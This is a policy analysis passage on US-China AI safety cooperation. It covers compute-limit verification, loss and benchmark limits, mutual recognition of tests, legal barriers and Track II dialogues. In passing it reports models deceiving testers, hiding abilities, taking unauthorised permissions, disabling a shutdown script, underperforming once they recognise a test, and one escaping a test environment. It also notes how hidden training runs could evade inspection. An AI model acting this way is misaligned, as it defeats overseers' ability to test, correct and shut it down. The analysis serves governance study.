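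More recent evidence about Chinese priorities is mixed. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as complying with government rules, and that regulators still cared mostly about controlling information. He expected proposals about AI escaping human control to make little progress, but thought proposals to stop criminals from misusing AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had a better chance. Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more hopeful about loss of control, partly because of Xi's speech. In the essays by Graylin and colleagues, Triolo quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

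### How one government could check another's promise

The September 2026 agreement on an AI dialogue and incident channel has no verification mechanism, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. Two months later, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a study of how the two countries might develop one. It argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which Washington and Beijing can cooperate, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

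Suppose the US and China agreed that any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations must tell both governments and test the model before release. Biden's executive order required American developers to report models above the same threshold to the US government.

A leading AI chip of the H100's generation can do about 10^15 operations a second. It spends part of its time waiting for data, so a realistic rate is 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, each chip would do about 3.5 × 10^19 operations. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

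The result fits what is known about real training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. Those chips were about a third as fast, so GPT-4 would have taken roughly a quarter of 10^26 operations.

The next table compares three possible limits with ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese companies could use 2.8 million H100 equivalents in April 2026.

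| Limit on a training run | Chip-days | Chips needed for 100 days | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 290,000 | 2,900 | 0.1% |
| 10^26 operations | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 1% |
| 10^27 operations | 29 million | 290,000 | 10% |

Each government would begin by declaring its large data centres, the chips in each and the training runs that companies planned. A false declaration would at least give the other side a specific claim to disprove.

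The other side would then count the chips. It could do this by comparing the declarations with the records of companies that make chips and other specialised data centre equipment, and by following each new chip from the factory to its owner. Counting would work much less well for chips already in China. Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled in by the end of 2025 ranged from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The difference between those figures is about 45 times the number of chips needed for a secret run at the 10^26 limit.

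Inspectors could visit the declared sites, count the chips and check the buildings for hidden rooms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests using security cameras, which most data centres already have, and satellite or aerial images, including infrared ones that show heat. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, 29,000 chips would use about 40 megawatts. That is enough to attract attention, but many ordinary data centres use as much.

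The last step would be to test what the chips had been doing. A developer normally saves copies of a model periodically during training. An inspector could choose two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them and check whether the result matched the later copy. This would require access to the model and its training data, so the developer would probably insist on doing it in a closed room on its own computers. The inspector could also compare the total computation the chips recorded with the amount the declared run required. The two sides would then test the finished model for dangerous abilities.

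A company could try to hide a run by dividing it among many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that this would make inspections less effective, though records of each chip's movements and whistleblower reports could still expose the run. But Colville found that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy. An engineer whose employer holds their passport would also take a great risk by speaking out.

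### Why a compute limit now catches less

Limits on training compute have always been a substitute for limiting danger directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that governments would ideally approve a developer's whole case that its model was safe, but that the science was too immature, so the study used compute instead. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (October 2024) had also defended compute thresholds, arguing that the most capable language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Regulators could therefore use a threshold to decide which models to test while leaving small companies alone.

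In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many far fewer. A threshold at that level would therefore have missed most of that year's models from a leading developer.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for compute-based international agreements and noted that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may still have exceeded the threshold. If he is right, a limit of 10^26 would still cover the very best models but miss others that a government might want to test.

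Governments could lower the limit to 10^25. A hidden run would then need only 2,900 chips and about 4 megawatts, which would make it much harder to find. Many more companies would also have to accept inspections, and governments would have to keep lowering the limit as developers learned to get more capability from less compute.

Counting chips would still be useful. A laboratory needs computing power for experiments, final training runs and serving customers, so its total stock of chips is some indication of how fast it can advance. Governments could verify a limit on that total more easily than a limit on single training runs. But it would restrict the whole AI industry, which neither government has shown any sign of wanting, and Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak agreement on restricting computing at all.

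### Limits based on something else

Two weeks before Kaplan's article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text. He wanted laboratories to agree on common limits based partly on this measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Developers then test it on text it has not seen and calculate its loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent, and the newest models give it more than 45 percent.

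A limit on pretraining loss would account for improvements in method that a compute limit misses. But after pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks such as writing working code. This can make the model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures comparing the loss of several models with their scores on a general capability index.

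| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what its developers want.

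Loss would be especially hard to use between countries. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss depends on how a developer divides text into tokens and on the data it uses, so figures from different companies are hard to compare. Washington and Beijing would need a common test text in English and Chinese, and would have to keep it secret from every developer, because a model that had trained on the text would predict it unusually well.

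Kaplan preferred to combine several measures, starting with benchmarks that test the finished model. These come closer to what governments care about, but nobody can run them until the developer has built the model. They also become less useful over time. Scores on MMLU, once a standard test of general knowledge, stopped rising at about 93 percent because some 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, according to Understanding AI. A treaty that named a particular benchmark might need a new one within a few years. Models that recognise a test and behave differently would also make the results less reliable.

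Kaplan also suggested putting outside auditors in the laboratories. The American nonprofit METR had examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks that autumn. It concluded that the company's public risk report understated how much its progress had sped up, which outsiders could hardly have discovered without access to that data. But Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group* (2026) reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. The company feared that the estimates would show others how to go faster, and it would have much more reason to worry about an auditor who reported to Beijing.

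Kaplan also proposed that developers wait for a period before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic had already promised to wait 14 days, and to postpone the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. A foreign government would also be unable to check any promise to wait, unless it could monitor the developer's chips.

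These alternatives need more access to the developer than a compute limit does. Inspectors can count chips without seeing a model, but they cannot measure its loss or its abilities without running it or trusting someone who has. This is a good reason to keep counting chips, even though the count is less informative than it used to be, and to use tests for the models that governments already know about.

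### Shared tests and mutual recognition

Governments often accept each other's safety certificates for ordinary products, so that a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat every test abroad. This arrangement, called mutual recognition, doesn't require the two countries to have the same laws. Speakers at a session in Shanghai in July 2026 proposed something similar for AI, according to Graylin. Several people there also told him, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

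The two sides would first agree on a set of tasks, a way of scoring the answers and the settings for running the model. Parts of this already exist; the Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass system, for example, covers hundreds of benchmarks. The two sides would keep some of the tasks secret from developers, so that nobody could train a model to pass.

Next, testers in both countries would run the same open-weight model and compare their results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side runs 500 tasks and the model scores 62 percent in the American test and 60 percent in the Chinese one. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points, so the two results agree. A gap of 15 points would mean that one side had set up the model differently or made a mistake, and they would have to find the cause before trusting each other's scores on other tests.

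Each country would then test its own developers' models and send the results to the other, which would accept them for agreed purposes. For example, an American hospital group considering a Chinese model could rely on a Chinese test of how well the model resists hijacking. Each government would need the right to repeat some of the other's tests. CAISI can already do this with Chinese open-weight models, but Chinese testers cannot download the leading American models and would have to use the companies' online services, where the developers can see the test questions. The arrangement also depends on testers having enough money and the legal power to demand access to models, which neither country has fully provided.

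If the two governments exchange testing methods, as Bessent expected, they could sensibly start with reliability, hijacking and refusals in different languages.

Biological tests are much more dangerous to share. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices try to simulate the main steps in making a biological weapon. Some can use an AI model and others cannot, and the testers measure how much the model improves their success. To design the test, specialists must decide which steps matter, where beginners usually fail and what a correct attempt looks like. Anyone who obtained the instructions and scoring guide would have a partial plan for a weapon, with the difficult parts marked.

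Cyber tests have a similar problem. A test based on flaws that software companies have already repaired is fairly safe to share, but it is a weaker guide to what a model could do against current systems. Sharing a test based on unrepaired flaws would show the other government flaws it could exploit. In both fields, a good test also helps a developer who wants a more dangerous model, because it shows whether each change to the training has worked.

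The two sides could share less by agreeing on which abilities to test for and which results are serious enough to require a warning. Each would write its own secret tasks and report only whether a model had passed, but the other would have to take the result on trust. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure computing environments, which can keep the test questions private while a model answers them. In principle, such a system could also hide the model from the testers, so that both sides saw only the score. Both would first have to trust the computer that ran it, and each would be suspicious of a chip from the other's country.

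Graylin's Chinese contacts were more open to discussing biological, chemical and cyber misuse than loss of human control. Misuse is therefore the subject the two governments could most easily agree to discuss, but it is also one of the hardest on which to share tests. They could still make progress by discussing safeguards, such as how a company screens customers who ask about pathogens, without exchanging the tasks they use to test what a model knows.

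## What blocks joint safety work, and what would make it possible?

The main obstacles to joint safety work are political and legal. Officials in the two countries mean different things by safety, and no single Chinese institution does CAISI's job. Laws and company rules keep each country's researchers away from the other's laboratories and models, and neither government expects the other to keep its word. The gap between their definitions of safety has narrowed quickly since 2025, at least on paper, but the legal barriers and mistrust remain.

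### Do both countries mean the same thing by safety?

China's binding rules partly support Graylin's finding that Chinese regulators care mostly about controlling information. Many of the duties in those rules concern content, labelling and user protection, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

Official guidance covers much more. According to the Carnegie Endowment, TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, warned in a 2025 framework that people could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The committee published a new version on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi's talks in Washington, and the internet regulator guided the drafting (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)).

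TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes risks that American safety researchers also worry about. It lists models that deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or take system permissions without authorisation. It describes one model that disabled a shutdown script so it could keep working, and others that deliberately did worse once they recognised a test. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and might exceed people's ability to predict and control it.

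They would find other entries stranger. The framework treats foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* notes that the framework also covers threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare", and includes a right not to be forced to take sides. If American officials accepted the whole framework as an agenda, they would have to discuss their own chip controls.

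The framework is also only guidance. In May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued a policy with more force. It names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from bad behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first in the world.

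It is less clear how much Chinese leaders care about loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that the government had raised the subject but had not decided on a position.

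Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, also signed commitments in December 2024 to test their models for dangers and maintain safety teams. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" for early warning. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, ByteDance has since set up a safety department and Moonshot has restricted the use of Kimi for hacking. Concordia AI also found that Chinese researchers' monthly output of frontier safety papers rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

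The results are less encouraging than the promises. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. The state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against hacking. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin that American chip controls make such problems worse, because laboratories short of computing power test less thoroughly. They may be partly right, but they want the chips, and testing normally needs far less computing power than training.

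Discussions of the two countries often exaggerate their differences by comparing Chinese regulators with American researchers. On the coordinated slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026, the two governments were closer to each other than either was to Anthropic. China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering", and Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

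Negotiators could avoid much of the confusion over the word "safety" by describing specific behaviour. "The model disabled its shutdown script" means the same thing in Chinese and English. The final text of China's agent standard will show how far China's use of the word has changed. If the standard includes a test that a model fails by escaping or resisting shutdown, and regulators hold back products that fail it, China will have moved beyond information control in practice as well as in its guidance.

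### Whom would CAISI call?

In China, several bodies share the kind of work that CAISI does in the United States. One of them, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of existing institutions that made its international debut at the Paris summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) described its founding as a pivotal moment.

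| Chinese body | Main work | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates AI services offered to the public | Can inspect training data and algorithms, and require assessments before launch |
| TC260 | Writes standards and the safety frameworks | Indirect, when regulators enforce its standards |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Trains models, tests them and studies safety | No known right to see other companies' unreleased models |
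| CnAISDA | Represents its member institutions abroad | None known |
| Tsinghua University's AI governance institute, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Define serious risks and propose ways to evaluate them | None known |
| Concordia AI | Monitors the risks of leading models and brings experts together | None, as a private group |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory would be CAISI's best technical partner. In his essay for Graylin and colleagues, Triolo points out that its engineers learned how to examine a model's internal workings and spot contaminated tests by training their own large models. But training its own models also makes the laboratory a competitor of the companies it would have to test. Alibaba or DeepSeek could reasonably refuse to hand over an unreleased model, and the laboratory has no known legal power to compel them.

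The cyberspace regulator has that kind of power but has used it mainly to police content. Zhao notes that even its inspections do not give an outside evaluator an ongoing presence inside a laboratory. CAISI has a similar weakness because it depends largely on companies' cooperation to see American models before release.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in 2025 that a new China-led world organisation would take over CnAISDA's role. So far that organisation, WAICO, has not done so. It has concentrated on training and access to technology, and CnAISDA was still taking part in the safety discussions in Shanghai in July 2026.

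China's regulator could authorise the Shanghai laboratory, or the state-linked institute CAICT, to test certain models and share agreed results with foreign governments, so Beijing does not need to build a copy of CAISI. CnAISDA could arrange the meetings. Washington would need to coordinate two departments, because the Treasury leads its talks with China and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. Graylin thinks the United States lacks both the officials to carry out a technical arrangement and the political support to sustain one, and he considers this the first gap to fill.

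Who attends the talks will show whether any of this is happening. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that Beijing often sent diplomats without technical expertise to earlier AI talks and used the meetings mainly to gather information about the United States. The Biden administration was also badly prepared. In *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass of Brookings called the administration's only formal AI meeting with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

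Information gathering isn't necessarily a reason to avoid safety talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the talks partly because they reveal Chinese advances and weaknesses. Each side probably learns something about the other, and engineers would learn more than diplomats. The presence of engineers would therefore be the best sign that both governments accept this exchange of information.

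### Laws that keep researchers apart

American law still leaves room for joint research. Export controls do not cover published work, so an American and a Chinese university could write a public test for AI agents without a licence. But the Entity List, Washington's main trade blacklist, closes off some useful partners. The Commerce Department added Zhipu in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, two months later. An American who wanted to send either of them unpublished safety software would probably need a licence, which officials normally refuse.

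Congress has considered much broader bans. Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill would have barred American companies from AI research with Chinese partners. Later that year the House attached the SAFE Research Act to its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with certain Chinese institutions, even as co-authors. Negotiators dropped it from the final text, but young American scientists still have to consider that a future version might penalise them for collaborating now. Their Chinese colleagues may be unable to get a visa or, if they work at certain companies, a passport.

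Washington could fix part of this without a treaty. The Commerce Department could issue a general licence for joint work on a short list of safety subjects, or the two governments could add AI safety to their science agreement, which now excludes critical technologies. Either document would be public, so anyone could see that the barrier had been removed.

### Access to American models

The leading American companies do not serve China, but Chinese researchers have used their models through overseas proxies, and Chinese authorities tolerated this, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026). By July 2026 the authorities had told users to remove Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws allowed American surveillance.

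Meanwhile, the US government had shown that it could cut off everyone's access to a model. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though accounts of what happened differ.

| Account | What Washington did | Who lost access | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | "Pressured" Anthropic | Users worldwide | A hacking incident linked to China |
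| MacCarthy | Used export control directives on AI models | Not specified | Partly the fear that Chinese users would attack American infrastructure |
| Rai | Banned access to Fable 5 | Users overseas | Not specified |

The first account comes from the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The difference between pressure and a directive matters because a company can refuse a request but not a lawful order. The accounts of who lost access could all be true. American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export. If Washington applied that rule to the models and Anthropic could not reliably tell who was foreign, the company might have had to switch them off for everyone. This is only a possible explanation, and none of the three accounts gives it.

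MacCarthy argues that the episode revealed a "kill switch" that will make other countries reluctant to give up Chinese models. The kill switch also complicates joint safety work, because Chinese institutes can test the leading American models only online, and Washington could end that access overnight.

MacCarthy proposes that both countries review models before release for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. A neutral body would set the standards, and approved auditors would test every model against them. American hosting platforms would accept foreign open models only if they had passed. This would give companies a way to earn access to the other country's market. But China has approved no American models so far, and an American company that passed the safety tests would still face China's political content rules.

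A smaller arrangement would be easier. Washington could license a few Chinese testers to use particular American models for a fixed period, and Anthropic or OpenAI could give them registered accounts. The barrier will be gone when a Chinese institute publishes an evaluation of a leading American model, run with the developer's permission.

### The dispute over copied models

American agencies made their fullest accusation about distillation on 8 September 2026, two weeks before Xi's visit. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. The agencies said the companies used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around bans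 on Chinese users, and that distillation was the core of their AI development. Beijing called the accusation "groundless", according to Lim and Kok.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released a month after R1, as well as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which could explain part of the discrepancy, but the stated dates must still be wrong for some of the American models. These mistakes don't show that the accusation is false, but they make it easy for Beijing to dismiss. Washington would be more persuasive if it published some of the account records.

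The two sides also disagree about what counts as wrongdoing. The agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful technique, but they object to companies using disguised accounts, breaking American companies' terms of use and taking restricted capabilities on a large scale. A Chinese company could see the same conduct as only a breach of contract by a customer who paid for the answers.

One American countermeasure could damage safety testing. The agencies advise companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, so that the copied data is less useful. A Chinese institute testing an American model could easily be mistaken for a distiller, because it also sends thousands of systematic questions. If the developer secretly altered the answers, the institute would publish wrong results and might later conclude that the Americans had deceived it. Registered test accounts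 would solve this, provided the companies promised not to alter the answers those accounts receive.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that later meetings could take up distillation once there was more trust. A published agenda that included distillation would be a real change, because Beijing would be discussing conduct it now denies.

### Is it worth trading blacklist removals for safety work?

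Chinese contacts told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour agreements. American sceptics say much the same about China. McGuire, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, thinks that the worst AI risks will eventually require cooperation but that China has little willingness to make and keep strong commitments.

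The goodwill gesture Graylin's contacts requested most often was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its various blacklists. Alibaba and Tencent think their own listings are unfair and are pressing American officials to reverse them. The request did not include Huawei, because it has accepted that its status is permanent.

Graylin sees good reasons to test the offer. The Chinese requests are specific and consistent, and Washington could delist a few less sensitive companies, then relist them if Beijing broke its commitments. Each government would learn whether the other keeps its commitments. In return, Washington could ask for progress on the international standard for safety tests that his contacts supported.

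Sceptics object that Beijing would offer little more than promises and meetings in such exchanges, while the companies might gain technology, customers and respectability. A joint standard could also imply American approval of Chinese rules on political content. Graylin agrees with the sceptics about Beijing's motives, but thinks an exchange can still leave Washington better off if it creates something new to check.

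How much Washington would concede by removing a company from a list depends on the list. The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of companies linked to the Chinese military in January 2025. Removal from that list would help Tencent's reputation and its dealings with Pentagon contractors, but would not let it buy restricted chips. Removal from the Entity List would help Zhipu more, because it could then buy many ordinary American products. It would still need a licence for the best AI chips, since those controls cover all of China.

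Washington has made a trade like this before. In November 2023 the Biden administration removed a Chinese police forensic institute from the Entity List so that Beijing would resume cooperation against fentanyl. The following year China imposed controls on three fentanyl ingredients. In February 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on China, saying it had done too little about the drug. The trade produced a concrete result but did not settle the dispute, and it seems realistic to expect the same for AI.

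Bargaining over which companies are listed is also objectionable in principle. The lists are supposed to identify companies that threaten American security, and using them as bargaining chips would support Beijing's claim that they are political. Washington could limit the damage by starting with a company whose listing it already considered poorly justified. In return, the company might let an agreed institute test its next model before release. Graylin regards any removal from the Entity List as the clearest sign that such a deal is possible. A removal followed by a completed test would be a better sign, because both sides would have kept a promise.

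Even if the United States and China kept a series of promises to each other, they still would not cooperate on every subject. Werbach points out that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws or recruiting spies with persuasive messages, are also useful to armies and intelligence agencies. Neither country is likely to give them up. China's minister of state security warned in September 2026 that Mythos and a specialised OpenAI hacking model could threaten Chinese infrastructure, and American officials give similar warnings about Chinese models.

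### What have the unofficial talks produced?

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have organised the longest-running Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Private foundations paid for the earlier meetings, which took place in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Colin Kahl took over the American delegation after serving as the Pentagon's head of policy.

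In August 2024 the dialogue published a glossary of AI terms. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped the two sides see where their views of risk differed and why. This is a modest but useful achievement, because the word "safety" often causes confusion.

Participants also agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions, according to Brookings. Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024, making it the best candidate for an idea that passed from Track II dialogue into official policy. But human control was already American policy by 2022, and the United States had publicly urged China to make the same commitment. The dialogue may have helped Chinese officials accept it, though no public record shows that it did.

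Participants partly want the talks to remain unofficial. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who has taken part for years, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* that governments can deny any connection with the results and adopt only what they like. This lets experts explore ideas that no official could propose, but it also makes it very hard to prove that the talks worked.

Scientists have also issued joint statements. Leading Chinese and foreign researchers signed the "Shanghai Consensus" at a dialogue in July 2025, calling for red lines and for AI that is safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. At the World AI Conference that month, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that self-improving AI might escape control. The 2026 framework repeats that warning and calls for research into common principles for catastrophic risks. The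 similarity suggests that Chinese scientists influenced the drafters, though the drafters could instead have been responding to OpenAI's accidents in the summer of 2026.

Other efforts have addressed different topics. DefenseScoop (2024) described a Track II meeting of AI experts in Thailand, held around the time of the official Geneva talks. In October 2025, former officials and experts met in Beijing for their eighth dialogue on the digital economy. They discussed semiconductors, among other subjects, and issued the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a wider international statement, covers subjects including loss-of-control risk and secure testing facilities.

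Unofficial talks carry risks too. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that participants could spread knowledge that helps others build dangerous systems, or reveal how capable their own side's systems are. Organisers can reduce both risks by choosing the topics in advance.

Track II dialogues cannot replace official approval, especially in China. At an October 2026 event reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan said that a "green light from the top" lets Chinese experts and officials start talking. He suggested beginning with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss already public incidents before negotiating what each must disclose. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on how to build test environments that models cannot escape and how to test models that notice they are being tested. Both countries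 have had a model break out of a test environment, so neither would have to admit a new weakness to start these exchanges.

The official dialogue gives participants in the unofficial Track II talks somewhere to send their work. If the two governments used definitions from the 2024 glossary in the rules for their incident channel, outsiders could trace an idea from those talks into policy by comparing the two texts.
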